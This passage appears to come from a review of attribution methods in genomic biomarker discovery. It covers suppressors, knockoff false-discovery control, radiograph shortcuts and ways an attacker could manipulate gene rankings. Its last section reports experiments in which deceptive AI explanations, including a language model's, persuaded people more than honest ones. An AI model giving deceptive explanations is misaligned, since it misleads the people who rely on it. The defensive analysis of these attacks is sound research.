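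Logistic regression classified 99.5% of the simulated samples correctly. Of the 370 genes with the highest integrated-gradients scores for a sample, 266 (72%) belonged to the right pathways. Picking genes at random would find about nine. When the pathways shared genes, as real ones do, the share fell to 43% even though accuracy was 99.9%, and a neural network did only slightly better. So between a quarter and a little over half of the list was wrong without any attacker. A top-ten list might well be more accurate, but Bontonou and colleagues don't report one.

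Spreading each gene's score over the genes correlated with it raised the figures to 100% and 96%. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the simulator makes the genes in a pathway rise and fall together, so a gene's correlated neighbours are nearly always in the same pathway. In real tissue, genes can be correlated for other reasons, such as being expressed by the same type of cell.

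A different error arises when one gene controls another. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) simulated single cells with Dyngen, a program that generates gene expression from a known regulatory network. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, drove each simulated cell's development. They then trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. Standard attribution methods tended to give more credit to the genes that the transcription factors control than to the factors themselves.

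Their remedy passes credit back along the arrows of the regulatory network. Suppose a model's output is the level of gene G, and each unit of transcription factor T adds two units of G. In one cell, T is one unit above the baseline and G is three units above. Ordinary integrated gradients gives G a score of 3 and T a score of 0. The causal version gives T credit for the two units it added to G and leaves G with one. In the Dyngen simulation, the causal version recovered the driving factors better than any standard method.

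The analyst has to know the direction of the arrows, though. If someone reverses the arrow between T and G, G gets all three units again. Michiels and colleagues found that the method tolerated extra arrows but got worse when they removed or reversed real ones. They didn't test arrows chosen by an adversary, and an analyst could also pick the network to suit a conclusion. The method also credits T in a model that never uses T, so its scores don't describe the model.

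The type of model affects the groups an analyst sees in SHAP scores, even when the answer is known. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) simulated samples that reach the same class by different routes, and grouped them by their SHAP scores. The samples formed four main groups with all three models tested: a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network. With the decision tree, they also split into many smaller groups, which an analyst could mistake for disease subtypes.

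Simulations can also make a method look better than it is. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Shapley estimates recovered the true ranking of gene interactions with a correlation of 0.789, compared with 0.412 for scores that examine one component of the model at a time. The paper acknowledges that its simulator builds in the team's theoretical assumptions, so the result mainly shows that the theory is internally consistent.

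### Features that help a model without being related to the outcome

Some of these errors don't come from noise or small samples. A suppressor is a feature that has no statistical relationship with the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the simplest example. Let z be the patient's true state, 1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let η be noise unrelated to the disease:

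$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=z$$

The second feature, x₂, is pure noise, and a model given only x₂ would do no better than guessing. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the diagnosis exactly, so the best model has weights of 1 and −1. In an ill patient with η = 2, the features are 3 and 2, and SHAP with marginal filling gives them scores of 3 and −2. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the average absolute scores over many patients are 2.53 for x₁ and 2.39 for x₂. A laboratory that ranked features this way would find two genes about equally important, even though one has nothing to do with the disease.

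Suppressors are probably common. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and the attribution then makes age look like a risk factor. The paper lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) had already found the same failure in simulated images with linear classifiers, which many people regard as easy to interpret.

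Haufe and colleagues argue that a method is unfit for scientific discovery unless a nonzero score implies a statistical association with the outcome. This condition is hard to dispute for claims about the world. It is less convincing as a criticism of the scores as descriptions of a model. The model above does subtract x₂, so the suppressor's score describes it correctly, although it doesn't provide the information about the world that the biologist wanted.

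A simple correction for a linear model is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output is z, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one record, as LIME does, then converts the weights in a similar way.

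PatternLocal was tested on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of artificial images with Tetris-like shapes in known positions against backgrounds with controlled suppressors. It assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than the other methods did. But the comparison involved extensive tuning on the benchmark. If the tuning used the correct answers, a laboratory with real data couldn't repeat it.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

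Simulations give error rates for simulated data, and a laboratory would prefer a limit on the errors in its own list. The usual target is the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are not truly related to the outcome:

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{irrelevant features selected}}{\max(1,\ \text{all features selected})}\right]$$

A rate of 0.2 means that, on average over many studies, a fifth of the selected features are false, though the fraction in any one list may be higher or lower.

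Statisticians usually control this rate with p-values, but nobody knows how to compute valid p-values for the importance of a feature in a deep network. Knockoffs, the synthetic copies introduced earlier, avoid the need for them. A knockoff has the same correlations as its feature but no added information about the outcome, so it shows how high an irrelevant feature of that kind would score. The procedure has four steps:

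1. Build a knockoff for every feature without looking at the outcome. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged.
2. Train a model on the features and knockoffs together, and compute an importance score for each.
3. Subtract each knockoff's score from its feature's score. The difference for feature j is W_j.
4. Find the threshold T and select every feature whose W_j is at least T.

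For a target rate q, the threshold is

$$T=\min\left\{t>0:\ \frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j:W_j\ge t\})}\le q\right\}$$

where # counts features and t runs over the sizes of the observed differences. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t is therefore a fair estimate of the number of irrelevant features that win by at least t. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious, which the exact guarantee requires.

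The following made-up example has ten genes and a target of 0.2. The last column gives the fraction in the formula when t equals the size of that gene's difference.

| Gene | Score | Knockoff's score | Difference W | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| C | 4.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| D | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
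| E | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| F | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| G | 0.6 | 2.0 | −1.4 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| H | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| J | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

The smallest difference at which the estimate is no more than 0.2 is 1.9, so the procedure selects genes A to F. With a target of 0.1, it would select nothing, because even a list with no losses needs ten genes to bring the fraction down to 0.1. Some researchers leave out the added 1, which lowers the threshold to 0.8 and adds gene H to the list, but the procedure then controls only a modified version of the false discovery rate.

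The guarantee holds for almost any importance score that treats features and knockoffs alike. A laboratory can use SHAP or gradients, and a poor attribution method will mainly shorten the list. This is an advantage over a plain ranking, where a poor method fills the shortlist with false genes.

A good knockoff is harder to make than a shuffled column. Suppose an irrelevant gene has a correlation of 0.9 with a gene that drives the disease. Shuffling its values among patients destroys that correlation, so the irrelevant gene would easily outscore its shuffled copy and look like a discovery. A proper knockoff keeps the 0.9 correlation with the driver, which makes the comparison fair.

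What counts as "irrelevant" also needs care. The procedure treats a feature as irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. This isn't the same as having no association with the outcome, or as having no effect on it:

| Gene | Predicts the outcome alone? | Adds information to the other genes? | Affects the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver with no duplicate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
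| A driver whose level is identical to another gene's | Yes | No | Yes |
| A gene that a driver switches on, with no effect of its own | Yes | No | No |
| A suppressor | No | Yes | No |

A suppressor therefore counts as a true discovery, and a list with a false discovery rate of zero could still lead a laboratory to study genes that have no effect. The third row also depends on measuring the driver exactly. If the measurement is noisy, as gene-expression measurements are, the gene that the driver switches on adds some information, and the procedure may select it.

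### Knockoffs with neural networks

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, found that feeding features and knockoffs into an ordinary neural network kept false discoveries low in most settings but often found almost no relevant features. DeepPINK adds a layer that joins each feature to its own knockoff, with equal starting weights, so that the two compete during training. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 samples, a target false discovery rate of 0.2 and ten relevant features, whose combined effect was a cubic curve. The table shows power, the share of relevant features that a method selects, with the false discovery rate in brackets.

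| Number of features | DeepPINK | Ordinary network | DeepLIFT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 (0.13) | 0.89 (0.17) | 0.90 (0.24) |
| 200 | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.04) | 0.33 (0.01) |
| 3,000 | 1.00 (0.05) | 0.31 (0.05) | 0.44 (0.14) |

DeepPINK's results are excellent, but the features followed a normal distribution, for which knockoffs are easy to build. Even with these features, the other methods sometimes exceeded the target, by as much as 0.12 for DeepLIFT with 2,500 features. Chance may explain some of the excess. The knockoffs were also approximate, because Lu and colleagues estimated the correlations from the data.

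*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) presents a method that doesn't use knockoffs. The analyst splits the samples into two halves, trains a network on each, and adds up each feature's gradients over the samples. An irrelevant feature's total is as likely to be positive as negative, so its two totals have the same sign only half the time. A feature's statistic is positive if the signs match and negative otherwise. In the experiments, the size of the statistic was the smaller of the two totals' absolute values. The threshold is then set much as it is for knockoffs, but without the added 1.

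Sawaya proves that the false discovery rate approaches the target or less as the number of features grows, for networks of any depth with a fully connected first layer. Several of the assumptions fit genomics poorly:

- The data must have a rotational symmetry that rules out some patterns of correlation between features, as well as features with only a few possible values.
- The number of relevant features has to grow in proportion to the total, which excludes a disease that depends on a handful of genes among thousands.
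- The analyst must fix the number of training steps in advance. A stopping point chosen from the same data needs a separate argument.

Gradients of opposite sign also cancel, so the method can miss a gene that is harmful at both high and low levels.

The simulations had 500 features, half of them relevant, and a target false discovery rate of 0.1. Sawaya compared three versions of the method, each using a different type of network, with two other methods. DeepLINK learns to generate knockoffs, and the Neural Gaussian Mirror compares slightly altered copies of each feature. The table again gives power, with the false discovery rate in brackets.

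| Samples | Sawaya, fully connected network | Sawaya, convolutional network | Sawaya, recurrent network | DeepLINK | Neural Gaussian Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.83 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.09) | 0.85 (0.09) |
| 1,000 | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.55 (0.08) | 0.64 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.07) | 0.66 (0.13) |
| 500 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.09) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.02) | 0.38 (0.24) |

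With as many samples as features, the methods that kept errors to the target rate found almost nothing. Many gene-expression studies have far fewer samples than genes, so a laboratory that insists on this control may often end up with an empty list. An empty list contains no false findings, but it tempts researchers to go back to the plain ranking.

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) also use knockoffs in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They score each input by the penalty strength at which training reduces its weights to zero. They train the network ten times and keep the features selected in at least half of the runs, or a quarter when they combine two scoring methods. With 100 independent, normally distributed features, 33 of them relevant, the combined version selected 97% of the relevant features and no irrelevant ones at a target false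 discovery rate of 0.1.

The results were worse when the features had a skewed distribution. The false discovery rate reached 0.29 in one setting with 50 features, almost three times the target, and was as high as 0.25 with voting. Voting evens out random differences between training runs, but every run uses the same knockoffs, so voting can't correct faulty ones. Liao and colleagues say they offer no exact guarantee. Some of their supplementary tables also list 200 relevant features out of 150, so the detailed figures deserve some caution.

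Their formula leaves out the added 1, which makes a large difference at strict targets. On a breast cancer data set with 30 features, they selected between 2 and 21 features at a target of 0.01, depending on the version. With the cautious formula they would have selected none, because it requires at least 100 selections to reach 0.01. What "controlled at 1%" means therefore depends on which formula the analyst used.

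### Averaging over many training runs

The selected features also depend on the network's random starting weights and on when training stops. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained the same network five times from different starting weights and got different feature scores and selections. The scores were least stable for weak features and for features strongly correlated with others, both of which are common among genes.

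They propose averaging the scores of many good models before comparing features with knockoffs. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, 500 features and 25 relevant ones, they saved the scores after each of 300 rounds of training, for 300 combinations of settings. At a target of 0.2, the model with the lowest prediction error had a power of 0.527. Averaging the 500 most accurate models raised this to 0.559, and averaging 500 models with especially influential scores raised it to 0.600, without exceeding the target.

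On real protein measurements from 675 people, some with Alzheimer's disease, the best single model selected 46 proteins and the average of influential models selected 61. Averaging every model, including the bad ones, selected only 8, so the choice of what to average changed the length of the list more than sevenfold. Gyawali and colleagues interpret the longer list as a sign of greater power, which is plausible given the simulation, but nobody knows which of the 61 proteins are relevant.

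### Could an adversary get past the control?

None of these studies tested the control against an attacker, but its assumptions suggest it would work best against a manipulated model, because the laboratory has to train its own model on features and knockoffs together and can't use a finished one from a supplier.

Dishonest scoring software could still favour real genes over their knockoffs. The laboratory can prevent this by putting each gene and its knockoff in random order and keeping the order secret. For an irrelevant gene, the two columns are statistically interchangeable even when the outcomes are known, so the software could identify the real one only by chance. The protection fails if the attacker can recognise the real columns from a copy of the original data.

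An attacker who supplies the knockoffs has an easier job, and could make many irrelevant genes look like discoveries by replacing proper knockoffs with shuffled columns. A laboratory can check for this without using the outcome by comparing each knockoff's correlations with those of the gene it copies. This check is incomplete, as the skewed data of Liao and colleagues show.

Neither knockoffs nor data splitting can detect false records. If an attacker adds patients in whom an irrelevant gene rises with the disease, the gene carries information about the outcome in the altered data, so selecting it is correct by the procedure's standard. The same is true of genes affected by how long a hospital stored its samples. Splitting the data makes a single false patient less useful to an attacker, because that patient falls into only one half and the smaller of the two scores counts, but nine false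 patients would usually affect both halves.

Knockoffs are random, so a new set can give a different list of selected features. An analyst could try many sets and report the most convenient list, much as in p-hacking. The guarantee covers only a procedure fixed in advance, so a preregistered plan would also have to specify the seed for the knockoffs, the target and the formula for the threshold. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error is safe because that rule does not depend on which columns are real, but it is not safe to choose a model because it selects a favoured gene.

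Hiding a real discovery is easier than planting a false one, because a procedure that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero. If two genes are identical, neither adds information once the other is known, so both go undetected, as they do when knockoffs supply SHAP's missing values. Near-duplicates are almost as hard to detect. When two genes have a correlation ρ above 0.5, the standard construction that Liao and colleagues use gives each knockoff a correlation of 2ρ − 1 with its own gene. At ρ = 0.99 this is 0.98, so a gene can hardly outscore its knockoff.

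Somebody who wanted to hide a gene could therefore add a column that nearly duplicates it, such as a second measurement of the same gene, without falsifying anything. A laboratory can counter this by looking for strongly correlated columns before the analysis and testing each group as a unit. It then learns only that at least one member of the group carries information about the outcome.

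## Evidence from published science

Neither the research on explanation attacks nor the reviews of practice described below report a scientific paper in which researchers deliberately falsified attributions. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the attack papers use constructed examples and the reviews assess validation and reporting, not honesty. Neither involved a search of retraction notices or misconduct findings, so both could have missed real cases.

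Even a thorough search might find little evidence of manipulation. Investigators can sometimes expose a fabricated measurement by asking for the raw data, but an X-hacked ranking comes from genuine data and working code, and the analyst may have deleted the rejected models. A false candidate that fails in the laboratory may also leave no record. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, note that researchers who design antimicrobial peptides by computer rarely publish models whose candidates prove inactive. Biomarker research probably has a similar bias.

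### How much published papers disclose

Two papers from October 2026 show how many models an ordinary analysis can involve. *Integrative Computational Food Toxicology Implicates a CXCL1-Associated Fibroblast Inflammatory Remodeling Signature* looks for genes that link a fungal toxin in food to gut damage. The team tried 127 configurations of 11 algorithms, of which 94 worked, and kept the one with the highest average AUC across three cohorts. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient a higher score than a random control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Potential molecular links between triclosan exposure and osteoarthritis* chose among 113 pipelines in much the same way. Both teams then used SHAP to explain the model they chose.

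Both papers state their selection rule, and nothing suggests misconduct. But both used the external cohorts to help choose their models, so those cohorts no longer provided an independent test, as the food toxicology paper acknowledges. An analyst who picked one of the 94 models for its top-ranked gene could publish the same kind of SHAP plot, and readers would need the results for all 94 to notice.

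*Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (July 2026) compares eight algorithms and uses SHAP to describe the patterns they found. In the paper's own code audit, the team could not verify how it had validated five of the eight.

Reviews suggest that such gaps are common. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* appeared in April 2025 and *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* in June 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026) examined 70 studies that combine several kinds of molecular data, 59 of which train a model to predict known labels.

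| What the studies reported | Share | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The most important features | 82% | *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* |
| Details of a sample-size calculation | 2% | *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* |
| Fixed random seeds | 58% | *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* |
| A test on data from other institutions | 12 of 69 | *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* |
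| A test of the complete model in another cohort | 1 of 59 | Pilodiya and colleagues |
| Learned data preparation or feature selection confined to the training data | 11 of 59 | Pilodiya and colleagues |
| Available code or software | 34 of 59 | Pilodiya and colleagues |

Of the 22 studies in the breast cancer review that used an attribution method, only one tested whether its explanations were stable, and only two checked the biology in outside data. These figures count only reported checks. Some analysts may have run others, but readers can't give credit for checks that a paper doesn't mention. There seem to be no comparable counts of how often papers state their background data.

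Pilodiya and colleagues also describe a circularity that can make an attribution look like a discovery. Of the 70 studies, 57 predict breast cancer subtypes that an existing test, PAM50, defines from the expression of a fixed set of genes. All 57 gave their models gene-expression data, and none reported removing the test's genes. A model that ranks those genes highly has partly reconstructed the test, so biologists may learn nothing new about cancer from the ranking, even if it describes the model perfectly.

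### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. In the best-known re-analysis of such models, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

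Their first data set had the same design as those in the earlier papers. The positive images came from a collection of 408 radiographs gathered from publications and websites. Almost all the negative images came from a set of 112,120 taken at one US hospital. A network could therefore do well by recognising the source of an image without learning anything about the disease. The second data set looked safer, because its positive and negative images came from hospitals in the same region of Spain.

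DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the data set the networks had trained on, and 0.76 and 0.70 on the other data set. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in labelling don't seem to explain it.

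To see what the networks relied on, the team used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative training images, and a different set gave similar maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

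DeGrave and colleagues then tested the maps by editing images. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only slightly, to just under 99%, although the log odds dropped from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

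Nobody had tampered with these networks, and the attributions described them correctly. If somebody had fine-tuned a network so that its maps highlighted the lungs, the maps would have hidden its reliance on the markers. Swapping the markers would still have exposed this reliance, because that test uses only the network's output, but the researchers would have had to think of the test without a map to suggest it.

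The test at other hospitals was less conclusive than the large drop in performance suggests. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both data sets, so a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass. DeGrave and colleagues plausibly conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on positioning.

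Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection. It found no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It tested only sharpness and contrast, so those collections may contain other shortcuts, such as differences in positioning.

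The faulty networks probably did little direct harm to patients. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave says it is safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

### Do other cohorts and training runs give the same biomarkers?

*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* (Chakravarthy, 2026) tested whether SHAP selects the same gut bacteria in different groups of people. The study re-analyzed four public cohorts from China and Kazakhstan, with 401 people in total. AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.996 when models were trained and tested within one cohort, and from 0.51 to 0.81 when they were trained on three cohorts and tested on the fourth.

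The lists of the 20 highest-ranked genera (groups of related species) overlapped little. Chakravarthy measured overlap as the number of genera on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average for logistic regression was 0.135, or about five shared genera out of 20. For LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, it was 0.058, or about two. Random lists drawn from all 396 genera would share about one. But many genera are rare in some cohorts, so it is fairer to draw the random lists only from genera common in each cohort. Those lists would share about two, so LightGBM's overlap was no greater than chance, while logistic regression's was clearly greater.

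The same data include a real example of background data changing what a score appears to mean. As in the earlier two-gene example, a feature's score in a linear model depends on how its level compares with the background average, so a different background can reverse the sign. The genus *Akkermansia* had a positive weight in all four cohorts, so a higher level always raised the predicted risk of Alzheimer's. But its average score was positive in two cohorts and negative in the other two, which Chakravarthy attributes to the background data. A reader relying on the sign could have concluded that the bacteria are harmful in some populations and protective in others.

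One cohort raises the same doubt as the radiographs. Its AUC was 0.996, and none of 1,000 random reassignments of the diagnoses produced a similar score. But the average length of the DNA reads was exactly 600 bases for all 30 patients and 602 for all 30 controls. Chakravarthy trimmed the reads to equal length, so the models couldn't use this difference directly, but it could mean that a laboratory processed the two groups separately. Still, models trained on the other three cohorts predicted this one better than any other, which suggests that some of the signal is real, though the available data don't show how much.

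Honest analyses of small samples often produce different shortlists, so low overlap doesn't prove that the selected bacteria are irrelevant. *REDE* (2026) ranks genes with an ordinary statistical test instead of SHAP, in nine cohorts covering three cancers. The main cohort for each cancer shared between 0% and 28% of its top 25 genes with the independent cohorts. The main pancreatic cancer cohort shared none with either of its independent cohorts. Cohorts agreed much better on the direction of a gene's expression change in disease than on its rank. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from small samples and short lists, and replacing SHAP with a conventional test wouldn't remove it.

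Rankings also change when the patients stay the same. Caraker and colleagues measured a 48% reversal rate on breast cancer data for one pair of closely correlated measurements. For three other pairs, the order reversed in 28%, 36% and 42% of comparisons between 50 models. Published studies had presented rankings of these measurements as stable. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) used SHAP to rank 351 biomolecules in neural networks. The eight with the best average ranks were usually in the upper part of the list, but in individual training runs they ranked anywhere from the top 1% to around the middle. A fall of that size in a single ranking is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

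Repeated fitting can make a shortlist more useful as well as reveal its weakness. *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum*, from October 2026, describes 50 refitted models. Five of the 13 genes appeared in all 50 models, and each of the others appeared in 38% to 98% of them. The five alone had an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.924 for all 13. Because the team chose the five using the same data, the higher AUC doesn't show that the shorter list is better. A laboratory would still have good reason to test those five genes first.

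### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the disease

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a laboratory that solves all these problems still can't conclude how the disease works, even though its model predicts well and its attribution describes the model correctly. They call a model reliable if its predictions match real outcomes, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model. Neither check tests the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes, so improving both doesn't provide evidence about them.

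The side markers on the radiographs stopped predicting the diagnosis at new hospitals, so testing there revealed the problem. But suppose that patients' positioning matched the diagnosis at every hospital available for testing. A network that used positioning would then make the same predictions as one that used the lungs, and no test on those hospitals' data could distinguish them. Data from more hospitals would help only if it included patients whose positioning didn't match their diagnosis. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature a network uses. If such patients never occur naturally, researchers have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everybody alike. Either choice requires knowledge that the model and its explanation don't provide.

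Oh and Jin extend the argument to a model that agrees with the real system for every possible input. Even this model could reach its answers through different internal steps, which matters to someone studying mechanisms but less to a laboratory that only wants to know which genes affect an outcome. A model that correctly predicts the effect of every combination of gene levels, including combinations that never occur naturally, must depend on the right genes. Real data never cover all those combinations, so the radiograph example is the more serious problem for discovery.

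One response is to build known biology into the model so that it can represent only plausible mechanisms. Oh and Jin agree that this can work, but point out that the built-in biology is itself a claim that needs outside support. The causal version of integrated gradients has the same limitation, since it depends on the analyst drawing the regulatory arrows correctly.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more favourable, arguing that attributions can give scientists justified understanding even though they describe a model imperfectly. Oh and Jin make the more modest claim that an attribution can suggest a hypothesis if prior theory, independent evidence or a feasible experiment gives researchers a way to assess it. Boge and Mosig similarly propose testing attributions with new experiments. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give an attribution before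 it is tested. The modest view seems safer given the possibility of manipulation, because a laboratory that treats its gene ranking as a list of hypotheses would waste an experiment on a planted gene but not publish it as a finding.

The right test depends on the claim. Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, propose different evidence for different uses of a molecule in cancer research:

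- A diagnostic biomarker has to show the same association in independent samples, but it doesn't have to affect the tumour.
- A drug target needs an experiment in which changing the molecule changes something relevant to the disease.
- A delivery target, to which a drug can attach, has to be accessible on the tumour's surface, even if the tumour could survive without it.

Modhukur and colleagues apply their framework to an ovarian cancer study whose title calls the gene *NR5A1* a "candidate biomarker and druggable target". An explanation method had singled out the gene, and the separate evidence for its link to treatment response came from ten tumours. The study's researchers tested 18 genes in those tumours without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the genes had a real association, 18 independent tests would have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result.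 Modhukur and colleagues conclude that neither label has enough support yet. Nobody has tested their proposed framework in practice.

### What outside checks would catch

The table shows which checks would probably expose a falsely important gene if the people running them train their own models and choose their own background data.

| Reason the gene ranks highly | Several new models on the original data | New models on an independent cohort | Changing the gene in the laboratory |
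|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the supplied model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst chose a misleading background sample | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier added false training records | No | Yes, unless the cohorts share that supplier | Yes |
| The analyst searched for a model that favours it over a near-duplicate | Only if the new analysis also varies the methods | Only if the new analysis also varies the methods | Yes, if the experiment leaves the near-duplicate unchanged |
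| It reflects how long a hospital stored its samples | No | Only if storage differs in the new cohort | Yes |

Retraining takes the fewest resources of these checks. Each of the main radiograph networks took about five hours to train on one graphics processor, so 19 new versions would take about four days. But retraining requires the original data and a clear description of the method, which many papers don't provide. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, from May 2026, adds that privacy rules and proprietary code can stop outsiders from repeating an analysis.

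Using another cohort can also take little time and money if the data are already public, and a single independent researcher carried out the Alzheimer's re-analysis. However, suitable cohorts are scarce, and 62 of the 70 studies in the breast cancer review used the same collection of patients. Recruiting new patients takes far more time and money. Statistical correction is no substitute for another cohort, at least in the Alzheimer's data, where two methods for removing differences between cohorts changed the average AUC on unseen cohorts by no more than 0.007.

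Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence that a gene has an effect, but each candidate needs its own test. The simulations suggest that many candidates may fail even when nobody has manipulated the ranking. A failed test doesn't show whether the gene ranked highly because of an attack, a confounder or chance. The gene may still be a useful diagnostic biomarker, since a biomarker can track a disease without affecting it.

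Testing a shortlist of genes doesn't protect against an attacker who keeps a real gene off the list, because the laboratory never tests that gene. Retraining the model or using a new cohort might restore it. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to test genes outside the shortlist, and testing 15,000 genes one at a time would take 1,500 times as many experiments as testing ten.

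## Experiments on those who read the results: people and AI research agents

Someone has to doubt a manipulated ranking before they will run the checks that would expose it. Several teams have tested whether people notice false explanations, but their participants were members of the public, law students and doctors, not scientists choosing genes to study. Many of the experiments also changed the model's answer, whereas an explanation attack changes only the explanation.

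### Members of the public

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, showed people film reviews that a neural network had labelled positive or negative, with the words that supported the label highlighted. In the deceptive version, the label was reversed and the highlighted words supported the reversed label, so a warm review could appear as negative with its few critical words highlighted. The team recruited 200 people online to judge 25 reviews each, and kept the 140 who spent at least five seconds per question and varied their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that the label was correct was 3.74 for the honest version and 3.58 for the deceptive one (p = 0.008).

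On balance, people agreed with the deceptive labels even though they could read the whole review. Either persuasive highlights or inattentive participants could explain the small gap, and the experiment had no group that saw labels without highlights. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a larger experiment with a comparable group, in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after seeing a language model's verdict on each, with or without a written explanation. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

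Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI-written answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating. They cited the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they cited their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

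The first comparison probably exaggerates how persuasive the explanations were, because people who recognised a wrong answer would tend to give their own knowledge as the reason, leaving mostly people who hadn't noticed the error. Still, those people were the majority. The most persuasive explanations combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, as scientific papers do when they present a feature ranking.

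Software can sometimes detect deceptive explanations that people miss. Schneider and colleagues trained detectors on explanations labelled honest or deceptive. The detectors were right more than 90% of the time when the alteration was strong, but rarely more than 60% when it was slight, compared with 50% for guessing. A second method, which needs no labelled examples, trains 35 substitute models on the suspect model's reported predictions and checks whether the reported explanations are outliers, much like the earlier comparison with 19 retrained models.

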